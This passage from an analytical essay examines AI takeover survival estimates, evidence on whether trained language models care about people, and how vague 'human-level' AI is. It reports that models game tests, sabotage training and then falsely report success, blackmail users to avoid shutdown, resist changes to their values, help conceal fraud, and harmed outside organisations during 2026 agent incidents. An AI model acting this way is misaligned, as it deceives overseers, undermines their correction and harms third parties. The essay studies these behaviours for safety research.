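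The first estimate depends mostly on his view that an AI has about an 85% chance of having at least slight concern for people. He thinks there is about a 15% chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough, after allowing for AIs that care a lot. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives about a 72% chance that people survive industrial growth, and he raises this slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

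Greenblatt's reasons for the 85% include the AI's own preferences and the possibility that others, such as aliens it might meet later, would give it something in return for keeping us alive. The reader who proposed the example with stars gives slight concern no more than a 10–15% chance, partly because an AI that cared about people in a way we would recognise probably wouldn't have taken over. Using that figure in Greenblatt's calculation, with the rest unchanged, raises the chance of mass death from industrial growth from about 25% to about 90%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks slight concern is.

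Greenblatt's first figures in the 2023 discussion implied about a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. He later revised them to imply no more than 20%, then raised the estimate to 25% in his 2025 notes. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and doesn't think moderate changes to the figures should affect what people do, since losing control would be terrible even if most people survived. Shulman thinks the difference matters more. He argues that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so nobody should tell them that death is nearly certain if it isn't.

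An average of half the population dying could mean that about four billion people die, or that there is an even chance of everyone or nobody dying. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects something closer to the second, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they probably wouldn't die merely as a by-product of industrial growth. For that to happen, he says, an AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly, and care enough about people not to kill them in the process but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards. Levin is right that this combination sounds strange, but it is less strange if the AI avoids violence during the takeover because violence is risky. It could then spare people at first for its own safety, and let them die once its safety no longer depended on sparing them.

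## Whether trained AI systems turn out indifferent

Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would survive a takeover depends mostly on whether an AI would care about them at least slightly. Researchers can't test a superintelligence for this, but they can test today's language models. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until it behaves as they want in training, and then try to find out how it behaves elsewhere. The planners in the earlier examples instead followed a scoring rule, such as rule A, that someone had written for them.

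### Three stages of training

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. It can better predict how a story continues after a child falls into a river if it has learned that bystanders usually try to rescue the child. But it also has to predict what the murderer says next in a thriller. Pretraining therefore teaches the network a lot about kindness, cruelty and indifference, and how to write as a character with any of these traits, but does not settle which kind of character it will write as.

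Developers then train the network to act as a helpful assistant. People, or other AI models, compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters tend to like considerate answers, so this stage favours considerate behaviour. But it can't distinguish a system that gives weight to people's interests from one that has only learned what raters like, if both give the same answers.

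The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest repairs pass the program's tests 60% of the time and attempts that tamper with the tests pass 95% of the time. If the program scores both kinds of pass the same, training will encourage tampering. As under rule A, harm to other people doesn't affect the score unless someone has included it in the scoring. Training would tend to weaken the model's concern for people in situations where that concern lowers the score, though it could survive in others.

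Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model doesn't start out as an optimizer, a system that picks whichever action best advances its goal. Developers have to train it to act like one. The model comes closest to the reservoir computer in the third stage of training, which also has the least to do with how people treat each other.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

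A system is indifferent in the sense used here only if it has goals, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something close to goals by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

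P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have scores of 2 and 1, each with a spread of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 92% of the time.

No set of scores would fit random or contradictory answers well, but the fit improved as models got larger. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

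Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, as expected from Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models resisting a change. But larger models also more strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give them power through physical force.

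The ten-to-one ratio is less precise than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the score for saving *N* lives grows with the logarithm of *N*, so a fairly small difference in scores can translate into a large difference in lives. If the score is ln *N* plus a constant for each country, a gap of 2.3 between the constants gives a ratio of ten, and a gap of 1.4 gives a ratio of four.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own, and also as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange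 rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. (They measured exchange rates as a ratio of scores, so this figure doesn't translate directly into lives.)

The changes were largest in some of the categories most relevant here, including human life and the model's own survival. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

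Wording alone can make an even bigger difference. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 82 models on a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers under one description of the problem and in 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

In every setting, these models generally rank saving a life above receiving money, so they aren't indifferent in their stated preferences. But a model gives up nothing by stating a preference, so tests in which sparing people means failing at a task are more informative.

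### How much harm a goal outweighs

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older and fairly small open model, on 252 cases that combined 14 goals with 18 harms. In each case the model could either do the harm and keep its goal, or refuse and lose it.

They first had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then tried to predict its choices from a simple formula:

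leaning towards harm ≈ constant + *a* × importance of the goal − *b* × severity of the harm

The formula explained 56% of the variation in held-out cases, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. So the model behaved more like the reservoir computer under rule B, which subtracts points for flooded homes, than under rule A. But it nearly always chose the harmful option in 135 of the 252 cases, and almost never in 62. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths, and a decent person might have accepted some of the harms too.

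Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the cases into fictional scenarios and changed how the model met them.

| How the model met the conflict | Share of harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| Picks one of two labelled answers | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Acts by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Works in a simulated mailbox, with the harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
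| Same mailbox, but has to work out the option itself | 25.4% |
| Same mailbox, but has to find the relevant messages too | 2.8% |

The rate of harm in the last row is so low because in 84% of those runs the model never got as far as either doing the harm or refusing. Of the runs that did reach a decision, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable model would presumably reach the decision more often, so a low rate of harm in a weak model can be a sign of incompetence.

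### Agents whose aims conflict with people's

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional workplaces, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those particular tests. The tests were staged at least partly for effect. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told a journalist that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

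Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a new round of tests on more recent models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an AI company plans to train a model in a way that would remove some of its ability to report on itself. The agent running the project has objected that the model could no longer say it withdrew its consent, and the project leader has overruled the agent. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another AI model classified the results.

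Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs, and kept this secret in 11 of them. In one run it made the procedure ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. In 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, ten of the 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, interfered without permission but told the team.

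The agents disobeyed people, but if their stated reasons are accurate, they did it to protect another AI, so they gave some weight to another's welfare. A superintelligence with that kind of concern could still endanger people, just as a very determined animal rights activist could endanger a farmer, but it wouldn't be indifferent in the way the Riemann machine is.

In another scenario, a startup founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from his investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent his misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In a second run, it helped him at first, then found stronger evidence of fraud, reported him to the company's lawyer and warned the investors. Because the model's behavior varied this much between runs, it's hard to attribute a fixed degree of concern to it.

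Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to some of the models, so the rates don't rank models reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference.

### How narrow training can bring out a villain

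In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. The finding suggests that small mistakes in training could have large effects on how a model treats people.

Newer results confirm the effect but make it look less universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often prevent it by stopping training earlier. But larger models were more susceptible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that, after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport, models gave misaligned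 answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts.

These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had found after a little good training disappeared once they accounted for answer length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models with 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

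One explanation is that the narrow training brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a model that could push it towards misaligned answers. The pretraining documents that activated this pattern most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns could return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of the patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

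Under this explanation, emergent misalignment is poor evidence of indifference, because people matter a great deal to a fictional villain who wants to hurt or rule them. Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a model can switch characters after surprisingly little training, and that developers don't fully control which character they get.

Removing villains from the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Tice and colleagues pretrained models on four mixtures of data. Models from all four mixtures became misaligned after narrow training, including the group that had behaved best beforehand.

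### Whether errors become coherent or random

The stories about indifferent superintelligence assume a system that steadily pursues one goal. Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail in that way or by taking actions that don't serve any goal, which the paper's title calls a "hot mess".

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the mistake a model makes on average, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose two machines should each dispense 10 ml of medicine. The first always dispenses 13 ml, so its squared error is 9, all from bias. The second dispenses 7 ml half the time and 13 ml the other half, so its average squared error is also 9, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

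The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts still varied more, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

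Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as consistent or less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

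Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is a useful challenge to the usual stories, but error-incoherence is easy to misread because it is the ratio of variance to total error. If a better model reduces bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, its total error falls from 12 to 3 and its incoherence rises from 25% to 67%, even though its lower variance makes it more consistent than the old model in absolute terms.

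Giving a wrong answer to a science question is also different from having a wrong goal. The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the tasks' objectives were misspecified in any important way. They worry that where developers do train for the wrong thing, as in most stories about indifference, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

Systems can also correct their random errors. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that averaging is often impossible for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. But an agent can make several plans before it acts, and a proof checker like Lean lets it discard any number of failed attempts.

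### The incidents of 2026 and developers' risk ratings

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents harmed outside organisations while working on cybersecurity tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of these incidents with Redwood Research in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats. Anthropic attributes four incidents involving its own models to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the systems they attacked were real. It found no sign that these models had any goal beyond the task.

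Anthropic also rates the risk that misaligned actions by its models will contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that its models had limited, context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. On 24 July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the new model, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its broad estimate from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

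The ratings are hard to interpret because they come without probabilities. They also depend on a model's abilities and safeguards, so a model that was indifferent to people could still get a low rating if it was weak or well guarded. Anthropic is also assessing its own products. It deserves some credit for raising the rating and acknowledging that its audits before release had missed misalignment this serious, but that failure is also a reason to have less confidence in the earlier ratings.

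### Indifference, role-play, poor training or incoherence

The incidents are the best evidence for indifference, because the agents caused real harm while pursuing a score. An agent that treats outsiders as irrelevant to its task behaves much like the reservoir computer under rule A. But Anthropic's follow-up tests suggest that the agents weren't completely indifferent. The company reran its models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. The most reckless model largely ignored stronger hints that it could do real harm, but stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Another became much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A completely indifferent agent would have no reason to stop unless it expected someone to punish or correct it.

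Role-play explains emergent misalignment fairly well and may explain some of the staged tests, which resemble thrillers where the AI's next move is predictable. It is a less convincing explanation for the incidents. Two of Anthropic's models did say they believed they were in a simulation, but a third recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming this was part of the exercise. Role-play also offers limited reassurance, because an agent playing a part can still do real harm, such as deleting someone's records.

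Poor training would explain where bad behaviour comes from, so it can be true alongside any of the other explanations. Some evidence supports it. Stopping training early often prevents emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic's newer models also take harmful actions less often in a simulation of its worst incident, though still at rates it calls concerning. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, so developers can't be confident of fixing the problem.

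Incoherence fits the contradictory behaviour in the fraud scenario and the preferences that change with the writing task. It fits the incidents less well, because the runs in Anthropic's cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours and the agents worked on their assigned task for most of that time. Some of them reasoned badly about where they were but consistently pursued the same goal.

It seems most plausible that today's models give people some weight, but that this weight is unstable and a task can override it. That is more than the zero weight Soares assumed in his argument about an indifferent AI, but far short of reliable concern.

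### From today's models to a superintelligence

These experiments can't measure the slight concern for humans that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss, so a model that fails one may still give people some weight. A system that gave human survival a weight of one in a million, which could be enough to spare Earth, would still do the harm in almost every test like Jaipersaud and Creager's, because refusing would mean losing its whole goal.

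Passing such a test doesn't show that people would be safe either. An AI with the distorted concern that Soares described might well choose saving a life over receiving money every time someone asked. The distortion would show only once the AI had options that no current test can realistically offer, such as replacing people with redesigned ones.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Ten of the models in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario produced no secret interference in a combined 200 runs. Even if each run had a 1% chance of it, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none. A company might run an agent millions of times, and a superintelligence might need only one good opportunity. A capable system may also behave better when it recognises a test, which makes a clean result harder to interpret as models improve.

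Larger models have had more consistent preferences and a stronger aversion to coercive power, but they have also been more reluctant to have their values changed and more prone to emergent misalignment. These trends come from systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and developers may train later systems quite differently. If developers rely more on reinforcement learning from tasks, the human writing that taught a model about concern for people could matter less.

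According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them. That would help more than another count of bad outcomes. When a newer model misbehaves less often, its developers can't tell from the count alone whether they have removed the cause or the model may have become better at recognising tests.

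## What "human-level" leaves unspecified

The claim about an indifferent superintelligence starts with a machine that reaches human-level intelligence. To find out whether a particular machine had reached it, a tester would have to make four choices:

- the comparator, which is the person or group the machine has to match, such as the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive
- the tasks, which might be only desk work, or might include teaching, plumbing and raising children
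- the conditions, including how long the machine gets, which tools it can use, how much it can cost and how often it has to succeed
- the aggregation rule, which turns results on many tasks into one verdict

The phrase "human-level" leaves all these choices open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. That definition also lacks an aggregation rule.

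### One machine, several verdicts

Suppose a system takes five tests that a large sample of adults has also taken. These results are invented.

| Task | System's percentile among adults |
| --- | --- |
| Solving equations | 99 |
| Translating letters | 98 |
| Drafting contracts | 80 |
| Teaching a child to read | 30 |
| Calming an angry customer | 20 |

These percentiles average about 65, above the median adult's 50, so the system passes under an averaging rule. It also passes under a majority rule, because it beats the median adult at three of the five tasks. But it fails under a minimum rule, which requires it to match the median adult at every task.

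The system also falls short of experts. If a typical mathematician, translator, lawyer, teacher or receptionist is at the 95th percentile for their own task, the system beats only two of the five, and its average is 30 points below the experts' 95.

Someone who prefers an average still has to decide how much each task counts. A call centre that gave 80% of the weight to calming customers, and 5% to each of the other tasks, would score the system at 31. A mathematics department that gave 80% to equations would score it at 91. Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the tester divides the work. If the tester counted translation from five languages as five tasks, and the system did equally well at each, its average would rise from 65 to 80.

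A minimum rule needs no weights, and it comes closest to the ordinary idea of a machine that can do whatever a person can. But most people would fail it. If the five abilities were unrelated, one adult in 32 would reach the median at all of them, and with 20 abilities it would be about one in a million. People who are good at one ability are often good at others, so the real shares would be higher, but they would still shrink as the list grew.

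Adding a single task to the list can also change the verdict under a minimum rule. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that one task chosen to defeat the system is enough to lower its minimum to its score on that task. If the system scored at the 3rd percentile on a sixth task, its minimum would fall from 20 to 3, but its average would fall only to 55, still above the median adult.

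### Why the choice of rule matters more for machines

A system at the 90th percentile on all five tasks would beat the median adult under all of these rules. The rules give different results for the invented system because it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so it is fairly natural to rank them with a single word like "bright". A child who could translate like a professional would probably also remember last week's lesson. We can't assume that the same pattern holds for machines. According to Aguilera Briones, a 2025 attempt to test AI models on the main human mental abilities found them strong on tasks that drew on a lot of knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories.

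What people find hard is also a poor guide to what machines will find hard. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected it to fold laundry within ten years and put proving publishable mathematical theorems among the few tasks they thought were furthest away. Less than three years later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that one of the company's models had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

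Some evidence suggests that progress within office work is more even than this. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They mostly found "rising tides", in which AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, rather than "crashing waves", in which it suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so the study leaves out much of the work that AI is likely to do worst.

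### Two scores for the same model on the same day

The conditions of a test can affect the result as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. The score also depends on how many actions they take. ARC Prize, which runs the test, wants to know how efficiently a system learns something new.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses (the software around a model during a test). In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning level.

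| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most reports used the best score from each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, which came from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap between the columns ranges from about 36 to about 80 points. Astra did much better with no reasoning effort in one harness than with maximum effort in the other.

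It's easy to mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but much of the apparent jump to 99.9% came from the harness.

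OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. It said it was puzzled that Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did so badly at these games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

There is a reasonable case for either harness. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a machine that has to rely on its notes has a handicap that the human testers didn't. On the other hand, the Standard harness treats models from every company alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A model that can't decide what to write down might also have the same trouble in a real job. Someone who asks only whether Astra is "human-level" at the games hasn't specified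 which harness it should use.

### The people in the comparison

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This claim is about people as a group, so it would be true even if no single person could solve them all.

ARC Prize used a different baseline for the number of actions. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This sets a higher standard than the median tester. Suppose 100 people try a level and 40 complete it. A machine that completes it in slightly fewer actions than the median of those 40 has done better than 20 people who finished and the 60 who didn't, or 80% of the group.

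Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, using about half as many actions per level on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize also says explicitly that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. These statements are compatible because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many human skills, such as running a school, lack the fixed rules and definite endings of the benchmark's games.

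Even the cost of a person's work is hard to define. A full set of Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and effort. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and notes that most of this paid for their time and willingness to take part. If it counted only the electricity needed to power their brains, each attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

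### How often the machine has to succeed

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours (two working days) at 50% reliability, but about 3 hours at 80%. So the length of task the model can handle depends on how often it has to succeed.

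Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. METR's method fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. If the horizon at 50% is exactly 16 hours and the curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon at 99% is about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since 16 hours is a lower bound and four minutes is well outside the range of the two measurements. But it shows why an employer who can't tolerate mistakes and a researcher who can discard failed attempts might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

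Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. The forecast counts work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, which is a lower standard than many professionals would set for themselves. Success on separate tasks also doesn't guarantee success on a whole project. A project with ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going right, would succeed only about 35% of the time if nobody corrected any errors.

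People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need the human success rate on the same tasks. It would also have to let both sides check their work, or neither.

### Two dates for outdoing people at everything

The choice of tasks and the wording of a question also affect forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

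*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* supplies the figures up to 2023, and Portfolio those from the 2024 survey.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks. A machine that could do every task a surgeon does could presumably do a surgeon's job, so the two dates should be close together.

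*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation works only if respondents considered adoption anyway. Some may have done so.

AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap. It notes that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also estimated when four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and then thought of a job they expected to be among the last automated.

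That last request may be important. People asked about "every task" might picture a range of typical tasks and give a date when machines could do most of them. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate might give a date for that job. The first date would reflect something like machines' average performance across tasks and the second their minimum, although both questions call for the minimum. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the respondents may have had several things in mind.

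The form of the question mattered as well. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% date for machines outdoing people at every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which many people took as a sign of how quickly opinion was changing. The shift probably does reflect a real change in opinion, because both surveys used the same mix of questions.

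As a third method, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years for the respondent's field alone to reach human level.

These definitions settle some of the four choices. The machine is compared with human workers, it has to be unaided and cheaper, and "every" implies a minimum rule. But respondents still had to decide which workers to imagine and which tasks to leave out. AI Impacts told them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents would probably disagree about whether comforting a dying patient belongs in that category.

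Respondents also didn't expect machines that outdid people at everything to become vastly better than them straight away. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better in all professions within two years of first outdoing people, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

The Cybernews poll used a looser definition of AGI, which required only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks. Although more than a fifth of the respondents thought AGI already existed, Playtech reports that 52.4% believed reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The respondents may disagree about what current systems can do or about how wide the range has to be, and the results don't show which.

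Aguilera Briones concludes that we can't expect evidence about AI's abilities to settle such disagreements by itself. He recalls that a research team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did, but denied that it counted as general intelligence. His conclusion is convincing for a machine that is much better at some tasks than others. It is less convincing for a machine that beat every expert at every task under any conditions, because such a machine would fail very few definitions.

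### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The difficulty so far has been that people haven't said which standard they mean. Some critics think the problem goes deeper, because intelligence has no single scale on which to mark a human level.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, first published in WIRED, Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because he thinks minds combine many kinds of thinking. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but there is no accepted way to do it. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but nobody would call it cleverer than a person. Kelly expects machines to think in new ways that are different from ours, not simply better.

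However, we can sometimes rank things that differ in many ways. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of three abilities. A machine that scores 9, 8 and 6 is better however we weigh the abilities, while whether a machine that scores 9, 8 and 2 is better depends on the weights. Even without a single scale, "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningful for a machine that is ahead on every ability we care about.

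Kelly's argument also depends on his claim that no such machine will exist. He says engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does a bit of everything will perform worse than specialised ones. As evidence, he observes that machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

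This is a good reason to expect uneven machines, but a weaker reason to rule out a machine that is better than people at everything. Trade-offs are tightest when resources are fixed, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. To beat people at every task, a general machine also doesn't have to beat the best specialised machine at each one. A single system can contain specialised parts, just as a hospital is better than any one doctor at every branch of medicine because it employs specialists. Anyone applying Kelly's test would have to decide whether such a collection counts as one machine.

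Majumdar makes a related objection in mathematical form. He argues that "A is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies four other things, and writes the complete statement as

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

Here *T* is the set of possible tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is how performance is scored, and *B* is the budget of computing power, memory, time, examples and tools. The definition no longer compares the system with a human. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in their abilities, education and access to tools that no standard human exists.

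He then proves that a system can meet the definition for one mix of tasks and fail it for another, using one mix that contains only a task the system does well and another that contains only a task it does badly. The proof is correct, but a similar one would work for nearly any ability. A good doctor would fail an exam that was entirely about plumbing, and "good doctor" is still a useful description because we broadly agree about what doctors do. The result is a bigger problem for AGI because people agree much less about what an AGI should do.

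Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being an AGI, but his theorem doesn't quite support this. Suppose a system has to succeed on 95% of tasks. The theorem shows that replacing more than 5% of the mix with tasks it fails will disqualify it. A smaller change is enough if the system was already failing some tasks, but a system that fails 1% would still pass if another 1% were swapped for tasks it fails. So the label is fragile mainly for systems near the threshold.

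Finally, he argues that no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The argument uses the same kind of reasoning as Rice's theorem, which applies to any non-trivial property of what programs do. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever print the word "cat". This rules out perfect certification, but engineers still test software and accept some uncertainty.

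### Whether people are general

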